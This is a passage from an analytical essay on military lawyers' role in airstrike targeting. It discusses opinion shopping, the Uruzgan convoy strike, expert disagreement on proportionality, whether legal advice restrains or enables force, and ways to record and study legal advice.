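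That lawyer worked at Tactical Air Command, a headquarters outside the planning cell, and Deptula had not known that he received the plan. The judge advocate inside the cell, whom Deptula praises for enabling swift and moral attacks, apparently never refused anything. He may have solved problems before they reached the plan, he may have grown too close to the planners to notice problems, or nearly all the targets may have been lawful. The lack of refusals is consistent with all three explanations.

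### Ways around the lawyer

Commanders can avoid unwelcome legal advice by not asking for it. One interviewee estimated that commanders include their lawyers about half the time, though this is one person's impression. How much this matters depends on which strikes go ahead without a lawyer's advice. Leaving the lawyer out matters little when the target is an empty bunker in the desert. But if commanders do so because they expect an objection, the strikes that most need legal review will not get it.

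Another interviewee described a case in which three lawyers were asked for the same opinion. Asking more than one lawyer can be sensible, but it becomes opinion shopping when the commander keeps asking until one agrees and then relies on that answer alone.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a strike is doubtful enough that each lawyer has a 30 per cent chance of clearing it, and that the lawyers decide independently. The chance that at least one of three will clear it is:

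**1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.657, or about 66 per cent**

If the commander instead needs two of the three lawyers to agree, the chance falls to about 22 per cent. Consulting three lawyers can therefore more than double the chance that a doubtful strike goes ahead, or reduce it, depending on how the commander uses their answers. Real lawyers attend the same courses and would agree more often than this calculation assumes, so the effect would be smaller.

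The technical chain offers some protection against a commander who asks several lawyers until one approves a strike. If each lawyer asks whether a colleague has already answered, the commander cannot easily hide the first refusal. A rule requiring every request to include earlier opinions would have the same effect. Neither safeguard helps if the commander describes the target differently each time, because the lawyers can then honestly give different answers about what are in effect different strikes.

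A commander can also have the lawyer removed. During the Gulf War, the air force planner had one removed from the targeting cell because of a "clash of personalities", according to the Lieber Institute article. Jones found that access still depended heavily on personality decades later, and lawyers stressed to him how important it was to get along with the staff. A "clash of personalities" may also be a euphemism for a disagreement about advice. Either way, any later lawyer in that cell would have had reason to keep the removal in mind.

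Less drastically, staff can narrow the lawyer's role. In *Almost divine power* (Jones, 2021), lawyers report that they are often told to "stay in their lane" when they give unwelcome advice. That is fair when a lawyer presents opinions on tactics as law, but not when the lawyer asks how the staff know that a house is empty, because whether the commander has taken enough care to check the target is a legal question.

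### Advice as permission

Some commanders defer too much to lawyers and want them to make the decision. American and Israeli lawyers repeatedly told Jones that commanders asked "can we go ahead?" and other yes-or-no questions. A commander who asks this way speaks as if the lawyer could grant or refuse permission, but lawyers have no such power in the American system.

A commander who asks "Can we go ahead?" is asking whether the law allows the strike, whether it is worth carrying out and whether the intelligence is correct. A tired commander may understandably put it this way because the question is quick and the answer seems to settle the matter. But the lawyer can answer only the legal question, on the facts he was given, and the commander may take "no legal objection" as an answer to the others as well.

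One lawyer told Jones that his advice seemed to have an "almost divine power" to make commanders hesitate or depart from their intuition. This influence can save lives when a commander's intuition is to fire, but it is dangerous when the lawyer's answer removes a commander's doubts about a strike. The law sets only a minimum standard, and an officer who is uneasy about a lawful strike may have noticed something important that no rule covers.

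Other commanders went to lawyers for moral comfort. A senior legal adviser in the US Air Force felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer", because commanders were often looking for absolution. According to Jones, another lawyer thought legal advice reassured people that they were doing the right thing, and that this had an important psychological effect on those who had to kill. Jones draws partly on such remarks for the larger argument that lawyers also help to extend military violence.

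Many of the lawyers who gave these accounts were uneasy about having so much power, so the accounts do not sound like boasts, even though lawyers might be expected to exaggerate their influence. Some military lawyers have suffered from post-traumatic stress disorder or from moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Jones doubts that their training always prepares them for this. Most of the American commanders he asked held the lawyer responsible for a strike, which also suggests that the lawyers were not exaggerating.

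The same officer can both defer to legal advice and disregard it. A commander who treats a lawyer's approval as permission has a strong reason to avoid a refusal, which he can do by asking a friendlier lawyer or leaving out an awkward fact. One who treats the opinion as information has less to fear from an objection because he never expected the lawyer to make the decision for him.

Lawyers can discourage commanders from deferring to them by how they answer. Baker told his judge advocates that the right reply was usually "yes, but" or "no, but", rather than a plain yes or no. The qualification returns the decision to the commander. For example, if the lawyer says "yes, but only if the building is still empty", the commander has to find out whether it is. A lawyer with ten seconds may have time for only one condition, so he has to choose the one most likely to matter.

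### What commanders say

Admiral John Richardson, who headed the US Navy as Chief of Naval Operations, told the CNAS audience how he had used his lawyer in earlier commands. He held a short stand-up meeting every morning, and the lawyer always attended. When he commanded the submarine force, lawyers were central to updating its rules of engagement.

Richardson accepted that there was "a kernel of truth" in the complaint about excessive caution, but he blamed commanders for it. He thought the lawyer should give thorough advice so that the commander can decide where to take risks, which is close to the official theory of the job. But he was a retired admiral speaking in public to an audience that included several former Judge Advocates General, so his account is better evidence of how a good commander thinks he should behave than of how most commanders do behave.

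Deptula also values military lawyers. One example he gives of their help is from 1998, when he commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. His orders required aircrew to get his approval before using weapons, even when the law already allowed them to defend themselves. After an Iraqi site fired three missiles at American F-16s that December, he and his lawyer rewrote the orders so that the mission commander in the air could decide.

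The new orders also let aircraft respond to a hostile act by attacking any part of Iraq's air defence system, not just the site that had fired. A narrower view of self-defence would have allowed them to attack only that site. Turkey, which hosted the aircraft, had to approve the text, and Deptula was relieved when its generals did not comment on that provision. He says the Iraqis had no surface-to-air missiles left in the north by the spring of 1999, and he calls his lawyer's work on the orders critical.

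Deptula insists that legal advice in combat is only advice and that a commander may act differently because of operational circumstances. His main example is the night in October 2001 when General Tommy Franks, then head of Central Command, let Mullah Omar escape. Deptula directed the air operation and had two aircraft with 1,000-pound bombs waiting about 20 miles from the building Omar had entered. A lawyer pointed out that a neighbouring mud hut lay inside the area of likely damage, and approval to strike never came.

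Peter Gersten, who blamed the lawyer, remembered a different objection, about whether four companions were bodyguards. The two men may have been describing different moments of the same night. Deptula says the lawyer "did what she was supposed to do" by telling the general what was inside the circle. In his view, Franks should then have seen that killing the Taliban's leaders was worth the risk to one hut.

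Deptula has a good case if his facts are right, but they are less certain than he makes them sound. On his account, the harm to one hut might well not have been excessive in relation to killing the enemy's entire leadership, so Franks would have treated a fact about the damage area as a prohibition. But Deptula concedes that the drone's camera could not identify a particular individual, and he is sure of the strategic effect of an attack that never happened. He also mentions a rumour that Franks was thinking of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American aircraft had bombed by mistake in 1999. If the rumour is true, Franks stopped the strike for political reasons, and the lawyer merely supplied a justification.

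In this example, Deptula does not state explicitly that the commander may choose only among lawful options. Operational circumstances can make a strike lawful by increasing its military advantage, but they cannot excuse a strike that is still unlawful.

### The Afghan convoy

The clearest case in Jones's work of a commander disregarding legal advice is a strike on a convoy in Afghanistan. The lawyer told Jones that he had made it "crystal clear" that the attack should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present, but that the commander "wanted to strike the convoy". The people in the vehicles were civilians taking no part in the fighting.

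This may have been the strike of 21 February 2010 in Uruzgan province, when American helicopters destroyed three vehicles full of civilians after a military lawyer had found no grounds for an attack. The match is unproven because Jones's article gives no date or place, and the official record of Uruzgan differs from his story on the most important point.

Major General Timothy McHale investigated the Uruzgan strike and produced a file of about 2,000 pages, including interviews and a transcript of the drone crew's conversations. Holder (2021) uses the file in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* to study how the crew applied the rules. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs what happened at each headquarters in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.

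An American special forces team had landed before dawn near the village of Khod with about 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack. An aircraft found vehicles driving towards the village from the north, and a Predator drone then watched them for almost four hours. The drone's crew was at an air base in Nevada, and image analysts in Florida watched the same video.

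The analysts reported children near the vehicles. The crew disputed this, and after some negotiation the children were described as "adolescents". When the vehicles turned west, the crew thought they were flanking the team. An analyst wrote that they were too far away for that and seemed to be leaving the area. The crew never passed her assessment to the forces on the ground.

The legal adviser, Captain Brad Cowan, became involved by chance. A new duty officer took over at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar at about 7:35 a.m. He was unsure when the commander's directive allowed airstrikes, so he fetched Cowan. Staff there normally called the lawyer only after they declared an emergency. Cowan had arrived in Afghanistan the month before and had spent his previous tour defending soldiers at courts-martial and in other proceedings.

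Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the team, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan then told Lieutenant Colonel Petit, who commanded the headquarters, that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike. He had seen no hostile act or hostile intent and no heavy weapons. He also thought anyone analysts could recognise as a child in such a poor picture must be quite young. He recommended a show of force.

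Petit was under pressure to do the opposite, because Colonel Gus Benton, his superior at Bagram air base, had just telephoned to say he wanted the vehicles hit. Benton had walked into his operations centre and asked, "Have we dropped?" He believed that the convoy was still approaching Khod, and later admitted that he had missed its direction on the drone's display. Nobody at Bagram called the lawyer there.

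Petit nevertheless followed the substance of Cowan's advice. Another unit offered attack helicopters to make the vehicles stop so that soldiers could search them, and Petit agreed. But the team's commander at Khod did not know about this plan. He had concluded that the convoy was about to finish surrounding his men. His right of self-defence let him order a strike without asking anyone, and his helicopters fired at 8:46.

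| Place | What the officers there believed | Legal advice before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Khod, the team's commander | The convoy was about to help encircle his men | None |
| Kandahar, Petit's headquarters | The convoy was moving away, and there was time to stop it | Cowan found no grounds for an airstrike |
| Bagram, Benton's headquarters | The convoy was approaching Khod | None |
| Nevada, the drone crew | The convoy was hostile and probably trying to outflank the team | No lawyer on site |

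Village elders named 23 dead, while American investigators counted 15 or 16. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. The crew found no weapons in the wreckage.

In Jones's story, a commander heard the advice and attacked anyway. At Uruzgan, the commander who heard the advice mostly accepted it, and the officer who ordered the attack never received it. The lawyer Jones interviewed may have been thinking of Benton, or he may have assumed that the team's commander knew of his opinion. He may also have been describing a different strike. If so, his memory is the only public evidence for it.

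If the two are the same, a binding legal opinion would probably not have saved the convoy, because Petit had already chosen another course. A call would have been more likely to save it. The team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries, so headquarters could reach its commander only by sending a written message to the drone crew in Nevada. The crew would then radio the commander's air controller, who would ask him to turn on a satellite telephone. The legal advice would have had to pass through people who had spent hours looking forward to the strike.

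The team's commander insisted that he had told Kandahar of his intention between 8:20 and 8:30. The duty officer insisted that headquarters would have stopped the attack if it had known. The investigators could not settle this because the written reports available to them ended at 6:50. Both men, like Benton, Petit and Cowan, were giving evidence after a disaster for which they might be blamed.

Cowan's evidence was also unclear. He told the investigators that he had seen no hostile intent, but that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times". The American rules made this confusion easier because their definition was loose enough for the same convoy to count as an imminent threat or not. Since 2005 they had stated that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The team's commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes,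 while one of the helicopter pilots estimated about three hours.

McHale found no breach of the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement, but concluded that the strike went against the intention of General Stanley McChrystal's directive to reduce civilian deaths. His report criticised the drone crew for having "ignored or downplayed" evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force (quoted in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, Los Angeles Times, 2010). McChrystal punished six officers. The link to penalties therefore worked to some extent without a finding of illegality, but only after the strike.

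Holder argues that those involved had decided they wanted the strike, then looked for evidence of weapons, adult men and a hostile manoeuvre to satisfy the rules. In his view they were not lying, but their attention to the rules led them to ask whether they had enough evidence to fire, and nobody asked whether the passengers might be innocent travellers.

The transcript strongly supports this argument. The crew called one of the vehicles "a beautiful target", treated prayer as a sign of the Taliban and, when they saw no rifles, concluded that the passengers were hiding them. Holder slightly overstates his case when he says that nobody in the transcript appears to refer to the law of armed conflict, because Geographical Imaginations quotes a crew member who mentioned "proportionality and distinction", though he treated them as the ground commander's problem. Holder also accepts that he has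 studied only one incident and cannot show that others unfold the same way.

Cowan applied the same rules to the same video and saw no case for firing, which makes him the best counterexample to the idea that attention to the rules was itself the cause. Unlike the crew, he had not spent the night watching the vehicles with people who expected an attack, and he began by asking for a measurement.

### How close the lawyer should be

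Dickinson's conditions are hard to satisfy together. A lawyer needs to be close enough to the staff to learn about a strike early and detached enough to object to it. Living with the unit helps a lawyer learn about strikes early but can weaken that detachment. Liddick cleared a strike against his own intuition while working among men who had just lost a friend.

A lawyer can soften for reasons other than cowardice or concern for promotion. If he has been right to trust an intelligence officer fifty times, he has good reason to trust him again, and will ask fewer questions. He may also save his objections for important cases so that he doesn't become known for always saying no. This is reasonable if he can tell which cases are important, but the people watching the car in Kabul thought that case was clear.

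Distance has drawbacks too. The lawyer at Tactical Air Command who protected the monuments in Baghdad could refuse without having to face the planners every day, but he could judge only what was in the written plan. Outsiders are also easier to leave out. Cowan, who was new to the headquarters, gave firm advice, but less than an hour before the strike, because nobody had called him during the night.

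Rapport matters most when commanders can choose whether to ask for legal advice, because each objection a lawyer raises may make the commander less likely to ask again. A rule that staff must call the lawyer whenever a strike meets certain conditions would reduce that pressure. At Kandahar, the rule required a call when an emergency was declared. If it had instead required one when children were reported near a possible target, the staff would have woken Cowan at about 5:40, three hours before the helicopters fired.

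Such a rule, with the usual exception for troops under fire, would let an armed force keep its lawyers close to operations while making them less dependent on being liked. It would not make a commander listen or give the lawyer a better understanding of conditions on the ground.

An armed force could check whether working closely with a commander makes a lawyer's advice less strict. It would record each objection, including informal ones that change a plan before the targeting meeting, and compare the lawyer's first months with the commander to the last months. Objections might fall because the lawyer had become too comfortable or because the planners had learned what he would reject. To tell which, another lawyer who did not know the unit would have to review a sample of the strikes that went ahead without an objection.

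## Whether the lawyers' judgement is consistent and whether it limits harm

A lawyer who reviews a colleague's opinions may disagree with some of them even if the colleague was careful and independent. Disagreement points to a bad lawyer only if good lawyers usually agree. Researchers have tested whether experts agree on proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, and the experts they studied did not agree well. Legal advice could still reduce harm to civilians even if lawyers often disagreed, and it could fail to do so even if they agreed, because they might all approve too many strikes.

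### Judging the same strike

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) presented two wartime scenarios to academics, military officers and members of the public, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the four-year project, gives the size of each group.

| Group | Participants | Countries |
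|---|---|---|
| Academics in law, moral philosophy and the ethics of war | 289 | 11 |
| Military officers | 234 | United States and Israel |
| Members of the public | 960 | United States |

De Wijze and colleagues examined whether experts' answers converged, whether the answers changed with facts that ought to matter, and whether irrelevant influences swayed them. Academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the public, responded well to the relevant facts. But neither group reached reasonable agreement on what the principle permitted. The researchers conclude that civilians cannot rely on it for protection even when armed forces try to obey it.

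People can understand a rule and still disagree about how to apply it. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the problem to the institute as a missing coefficient:

**Permitted civilian casualties = coefficient × military value**

He said that nobody can say what the coefficient should be, and that the experts he had hoped would supply it could not. The coefficient is the number of civilian deaths a lawyer would accept per point of military value. Suppose two lawyers both rate an enemy command post at 10 for military value. The first uses a coefficient of 0.5 and would accept up to 5 civilian deaths, while the second uses 2 and would accept up to 20. For a post three times as valuable, they would accept up to 15 and 60. Both have responded sensibly to the change, but the second still accepts four times as many deaths as the first. They might also disagree about the 10,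 and planners could help with that by explaining what the post does, but a briefing cannot supply the coefficient because it is a judgement about how much civilian lives weigh against military gain.

These lawyers might still agree about most of their work. In a hypothetical set of 100 strikes on posts of the first kind, planners expect 80 to kill no more than 5 civilians each, 15 to kill between 6 and 20, and 5 to kill more than 20. The lawyers all allow the first 80 and all reject the last 5, but they disagree about the 15 in between. If the 80 strikes average half an expected death each and the 15 average ten, the disputed strikes account for 150 of the 190 deaths expected in strikes that at least one lawyer would allow. The armed force could truthfully report that its lawyers agreed on 85 per cent of strikes, even though they disagreed about the strikes expected to cause most of these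 deaths.

Answers in the experiment also varied by nationality, with Israeli officers tolerating fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Among both officers and academics, the level of agreement among Americans differed greatly from that among non-Americans. Daniel Statman, a philosopher who worked on the study and had helped to draft the Israeli military's ethical code, told the Israel Democracy Institute that Israeli officers were far less tolerant of such casualties than their "international counterparts", but the only foreign officers in the study were American. An officer's answer to a survey is also weak evidence of what he would approve when his own soldiers were in danger.

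The study is only indirect evidence about legal advisers, because it compared academics with officers in general. Judge advocates train at the same school, learn which strikes their superiors have cleared, and can telephone a more senior lawyer. This should make their opinions more alike, though they might agree on a wrong answer.

An earlier experiment suggests where some of the disagreement comes from. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings, which are military attacks on particular suspected terrorists. They tested two versions of the proportionality rule. The shorter one, traditional in the law of armed conflict, only requires weighing the expected military benefit against the expected harm to others. The longer one, which follows a 2006 judgment of Israel's Supreme Court, first requires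 that the killing would rationally serve the military objective and that no less harmful method, such as capture, would neutralise the same threat.

Under both versions of the test, the experts responded to relevant facts, but their judgements also followed their ideological preferences. The extra steps in the longer test did not remove that influence. The researchers had considered two explanations for it. An expert might process the evidence in a biased way, for instance by discounting reports of bystanders when he favours the policy, or he might treat the evidence as everyone else does but start out more or less willing to approve. They found no sign of systematic bias in how the experts processed information, which supports the second explanation. The two invented lawyers also fit this explanation, since they respond to the same facts but have different thresholds for approval.

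The evidence about politics is correlational. Researchers cannot randomly assign political views to lawyers, as they can the facts of an imaginary strike, so a factor associated with those views, such as military service, may explain part of the result. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Sulitzeanu-Kenan worked on both.

### What the disagreement means for a legality check

To test a legality check, whether a lawyer or a computer program performs it, one needs a set of strikes with known right answers. For the harder questions of proportionality, experts cannot provide one. Suppose 60 of 100 experts would allow a strike and 40 would forbid it. A checker that gives the more popular answer will match a randomly chosen expert 60 per cent of the time, however good its reasoning. Two experts chosen at random from a large group divided in this way would agree only slightly more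 often than two tossed coins:

**(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52, or 52 per cent**

A checker that scored 95 per cent on such cases would have learned the habits of the particular experts who marked the test.

Courts have given few worked answers to hard cases. In 2011 trial judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina over an offensive that included the shelling of towns. They also found that firing at the apartment of the Serb leader Milan Martić had been disproportionate. Appeal judges overturned the convictions in November 2012 but, as the legal philosopher David Luban notes in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, declined to comment on the proportionality finding. A lawyer assessing a similar target in a block of flats therefore has a trial court's answer, but from a case in which the convictions were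 overturned.

An armed force could make its lawyers' judgements consistent by setting the coefficient itself. Commanders would then know what to expect, and lawyers' politics would matter less. But the law doesn't specify a figure, so whoever chose one would be making a moral and political decision that would be built into every later review.

Amichai Cohen, who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's programme on national security, draws a different lesson from the experiment. He would concentrate on the process before an attack and on how the military investigates civilian harm afterwards. This is practical because two reviewers can usually agree on whether the staff looked for a smaller bomb or checked the building again. In the invented strike on the command post, the option of using a small bomb at night ruled out the daytime attack before anyone had to decide whether 12 deaths were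 excessive. But if the staff expect 40 deaths even after taking every precaution, they still have to decide whether they may attack.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by three of the experimenters, goes further and argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance at all. It proposes to approach the rule through virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. The test would be whether the commander acted as a conscientious person who took civilian lives seriously would have acted. That might be a good way to educate officers, but it is less useful to a lawyer advising one, because two conscientious commanders can settle on different numbers.

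The experiments tested only judgements of proportionality. They give no reason to think that lawyers would disagree about bombing an occupied school with no fighters in it, or about whether an image of the target is out of date. A legality check can be firm on such matters. On proportionality, an honest assessment would give the commander a tentative conclusion and note when competent lawyers are likely to disagree.

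### Military and humanitarian lawyers

Luban traces much of the disagreement to two professional communities. Military lawyers begin with military necessity, meaning what an army needs to do to win, and assume that the law must accommodate it. Humanitarian lawyers, such as those at the ICRC and human rights organisations, begin with human dignity and human rights. The two groups disagree about what particular rules mean and about which sources and methods could settle the matter, so more legal research may not resolve their disagreement.

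Humanitarian and military lawyers disagree about customary law, for example. The ICRC published a large study of it in 2005, and the US government objected two years later that states had limited treaty protections deliberately, because of legitimate military concerns. If a treaty protects something only in certain circumstances, a humanitarian lawyer may think later practice has extended the protection, while a military lawyer thinks states agreed to those limits and meant to keep them. Each side has tried to publish its version. A British lawyer told Luban that his government had finally issued its own manual because the ICRC study was coming and "we needed to get in our retaliation in advance".

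Luban asks whether a military lawyer should tell a commander that the humanitarian community reads a rule differently. He argues that the military approach should make room for civilian interests even on its own terms, because deciding what is necessary requires taking them into account. Otherwise an army could call any measure necessary if it slightly reduced a remote danger to its troops, whatever hardship it caused civilians. The argument is convincing against that extreme position, but it does not establish how much weight civilian interests should get, so two lawyers who accept it can still weigh those interests differently.

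Brian Cox, the former judge advocate who analysed the Kunduz strike, defended the military side on X in July 2025 after an argument with Kevin Jon Heller, a contributor to an international law blog. Cox accepts that there are two communities, military and humanitarian, though he calls neither uniform. In his view, the humanitarian one shapes public opinion but has no authority to practise the law at the "pointy end". He complains that its members judge attacks by their effects and tend to assume, for example, that damage to a church in Gaza is a violation because the law protects churches.

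Cox is right that damage to a church does not prove a violation, since fighters may have been using it. His claim that horrendous suffering in a war is "not an issue with the law" is less convincing. It holds for suffering nobody could have foreseen, but the proportionality test requires commanders to weigh the suffering they expect against the military advantage.

*The IHL / LOAC Divide Does Not Exist* (2025), a reply on Opinio Juris, the blog Heller writes for, rejects the whole division. It traces Cox's position to the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that wars are won by destroying the enemy's forces. The American army's Lieber Code of 1863 adapted this idea, claiming that "sharp wars are brief" and therefore better for humanity. The First World War discredited this thinking in much of the world, and former colonies later helped write more protective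 law into the Additional Protocols. On this account, officers who favour military necessity mistake an ideology they learned in training for experience. They are a minority, found mainly in the United States, Israel and some NATO countries.

The history is useful because it undermines the idea that one side has experience and the other only good intentions. But an officer whose beliefs come from training in Clausewitz may still be right about a particular rule. The reply also overstates how permissive the Lieber Code was by describing almost everything short of wanton cruelty as legal under it. As Luban points out, the Code limited military necessity to lawful measures.

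Neither account fully fits the experiment's results. Much of the disagreement was within each profession, among academics and among officers. Nationality divided both professions in the same way, which supports Opinio Juris's account. But Israeli officers gave stricter answers than the Americans, although the reply puts them in the same group.

### Whether lawyers restrain force or enable it

The proportionality rule can justify some attacks as well as forbid others. When governments negotiated the Additional Protocols in the 1970s, the United States lobbied for the rule. North Vietnam's delegation objected that Americans had used proportionality to justify bombing North Vietnam, and Iraq's delegate wanted to prohibit attacks on all civilian areas. Opinio Juris takes this episode from research by Jessica Whyte. The disagreement was an early version of the present dispute over the lawyers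 who apply the rule.

*Book Review* (Gregory, 2021) summarises the usual view that law moderates war by ruling out certain targets, weapons and practices and by limiting incidental harm to civilians. If so, involving a lawyer should make an attacker more likely to observe those limits. Much of the evidence is testimony. The judge advocates Dickinson interviewed described changing plans, and a study of Israeli military lawyers by Amichai Cohen, quoted by Luban, describes "courageous young lawyers who stood up to over-eager commanders" and halted dangerous and illegal operations. There is also evidence from individual cases. A lawyer kept two Baghdad monuments off the target list in 1991, and Cowan advised against bombing the convoy at Uruzgan. These cases show that lawyers sometimes object and that commanders sometimes listen, but not how often.

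Complaints that lawyers hinder operations are also indirect evidence that they don't approve everything. *Lawyers on Horseback?*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, answers an earlier article there which argued that judge advocates had hindered operations and disrupted civilian control of the military. The essay argues that they strengthen civilian control, partly through their work on policy. Such complaints don't show that lawyers refuse often, however, because a few memorable refusals, such as the one that saved Mullah Omar, can sustain a complaint for decades.

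Jones makes the opposing case at length in *The War Lawyers* (2020). In a passage quoted by Karnavas in *Book Review*, he argues that American and Israeli uses of law have helped in "enabling, legitimizing, and in some cases, even extending military violence". He means governments' interpretations of their rights and duties, the procedures for applying those interpretations, and the rules of engagement. He does not think law generally offers an alternative to force.

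Legal interpretation can widen the range of lawful targets, as the dispute over people who make roadside bombs shows. The ICRC's reading of direct participation in hostilities protects them from attack while they are only making bombs, and the American reading does not. Once a government adopts the wider reading, its military writes it into manuals and training, and a captain in a targeting cell applies it. The captain may check each identification carefully and never refuse a strike on a real bomb-maker, because someone else decided years earlier that bomb-makers were lawful targets. Counting the captain's refusals would miss that earlier decision, which is the most important legal decision in the case.

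David Kennedy (2015), in *Modern War and Modern Law*, explains why such readings are possible. He argues that legal categories have become "far too spongy" to settle the most important questions, or spongy enough for every side to feel confident in its outrage. He sees this as an opportunity both for military professionals and for humanitarians who want to limit violence. This qualifies Jones's argument, since a vague rule can be read narrowly as well as widely. Which reading prevails in a targeting cell depends mainly on who employs the lawyers and writes their orders.

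It is hard to say that the lawyers "widened" the range of lawful targets, because the United States and the ICRC disagree about what the law was to begin with. The United States never accepted the ICRC's narrow reading, so an American lawyer could argue that bomb-makers were always lawful targets and that the ICRC was trying to protect them with a new rule.

Military lawyers often accept that they enable operations and see nothing wrong with it. One Israeli military lawyer told Amichai Cohen, "Our job is to let the army operate", and according to Luban, American judge advocates repeatedly told Dickinson the same. Michael Newton, another writer Luban quotes, warns against letting humanitarian goals become the law's dominant or only purpose. He argues that rules written that way would drift away from military practice and soldiers would come to see them as irrelevant. This is a reasonable prediction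 about a rule that no army could follow, but if the argument were applied more widely, armed forces could reject any rule they found inconvenient by predicting that they would not obey it.

Cohen (2025, not Amichai Cohen), writing from inside the American system in the University of Colorado Law Review, is more worried. He writes that commanders generally want to take risks and expect their lawyers to find a legal path, even an ethically or legally grey one, while the Army's legal corps expects clear and ethically sound advice. Cohen considers this conflict a serious ethical problem, particularly when the person receiving the advice can damage the lawyer's career. A lawyer in that position may be inconsistent, restraining a commander in one case and finding a grey path in another.

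Restraint and enabling can also occur together. Total civilian harm from strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm from each. Suppose that without lawyers an air force would carry out 100 strikes that kill 3 civilians each on average. With lawyers it takes more care, and the average falls to 2. But commanders are now more confident, allies are more willing to help, and the force carries out 160 strikes:

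| | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without lawyers | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| With lawyers | 160 | 2 | 320 |

Each strike has become safer for civilians, but more civilians have died in total. In general, if lawyers reduce the harm per strike by a fraction *r*, total harm rises once the number of strikes grows by more than *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). A 50 per cent increase in strikes cancels a reduction of one third. In this example, the lawyers' claim that they saved lives and Jones's claim that the legal system extended the violence could both be honest.

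Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, makes a related argument about whole wars in his book *Humane*. The retired US Army colonel David Graham (2022) writes in *A Review of Sam Moyn's "Humane"* that Moyn believes American policymakers gave up seeking a lasting peace and chose to "humanize" armed conflict through strict compliance with the law. If more humane wars are easier to tolerate, they may last longer. The calculation is the same as before, with years of fighting in place of the number of strikes. But governments start and continue wars for many reasons, so it would be very hard to work out how many extra months of any war were due to its lawyers' care.

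### Why the evidence cannot settle it

When a lawyer's advice changes a plan early, there is no refusal to record, and planners may not propose what they know the lawyer will reject. Wider permissions to use force are better documented because governments publish manuals and announce legal positions. Researchers who rely on documents will therefore tend to see how law permits force more clearly than how it prevents it.

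Interviews fill some of the gap, but mostly with lawyers' accounts of their own work. Some of Dickinson's interviewees, however, were frank about colleagues. Luban mentions their account of a judge advocate who "went native" and did not report war crimes by members of his unit because he had been in combat with them.

No one has compared similar units with and without lawyers. A simple comparison would mislead, because armed forces put their lawyers at headquarters that also have better intelligence, more time and more senior commanders. Strikes planned there might kill fewer civilians even without legal advice. Comparing countries raises the same problem, since states that employ more legal advisers probably also have different weapons, politics and enemies.

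Even a fair comparison would need a great many strikes. Suppose that 2 per cent of strikes kill civilians without a lawyer and 1 per cent do with one. A study would need about 2,300 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the lawyer reduced the rate only to 1.5 per cent, the study would need about 10,800 in each. The Netherlands moved its legal adviser to the air operations centre in Qatar in the middle of the campaign against Islamic State, but a comparison of civilian deaths before and after the move could easily miss even a halving, because the Dutch released weapons only about 2,100 times in the whole campaign.

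### Records that would help

An armed force could begin by logging each request for legal advice when it arrives. The entry would record what the staff proposed, which facts they gave the lawyer, what the lawyer answered and what the commander did. The log would also need to include strikes that the staff refused, postponed or changed, along with the original plans, because a log of completed attacks leaves out the cases in which advice had the most effect. Investigators would then have to add how many civilians died, preferably after visiting the site.

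The number of refused strikes would not directly measure lives saved. If an attack expected to kill ten civilians was cancelled, the commander might have cancelled it without the lawyer's advice, or the enemy might have gone on to kill twenty. Reviewers could ask the commander what he intended to do before he heard the advice, then follow what happened at the target afterwards. Comparing his stated intention with his final decision would give a rough measure of what the lawyer changed.

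Duty rosters offer a better way to separate the lawyer's influence from other factors. If the order of lawyers' shifts is unrelated to the targets, each lawyer should receive a similar mix of requests over several months. Researchers could then compare outcomes on the shifts of stricter and more lenient lawyers. This would measure the effect of strictness rather than the effect of having a lawyer at all. The comparison would fail if staff learned to hold doubtful requests until a lenient lawyer came on duty, but researchers could also detect that from the log if it recorded when each target first appeared.

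Researchers could study some of this without secret records. Van Aaken and Sarel (2022), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, use short invented cases to study how different descriptions of a constitutional dispute affect people's judgement of proportionality. Researchers could do the same with legal advisers and invented target files. Luban's rule of thumb is that a lawyer's advice should be more or less the same as it would be if the client wanted the opposite outcome. To test whether advisers follow it, researchers could give them all the same file, telling half that the commander is eager to strike and the rest that he would prefer to wait. The difference in how often the two groups cleared the strike would measure how much a commander's wishes affect the legal advice he receives.

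Reviewers of real strikes should read the file before they learn how the attack turned out. *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) studies the risk that investigators judge a decision by its result, although they have to assess it on what the commander could have known. Having two lawyers from the same service review each file separately would also show how often such lawyers agree, which the experiments with academics and officers do not establish.

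Logging could change the advice. Lawyers who expect an inspector to read their advice may write longer and more defensive opinions, and commanders may ask fewer questions or ask them off the record. Armed forces will also want to keep the records secret, and during a war they have good reason to. An inspector with clearance could publish how many strikes lawyers opposed, how many of those went ahead, and how many civilians died in them, without identifying the targets.

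## Who controls the lawyers

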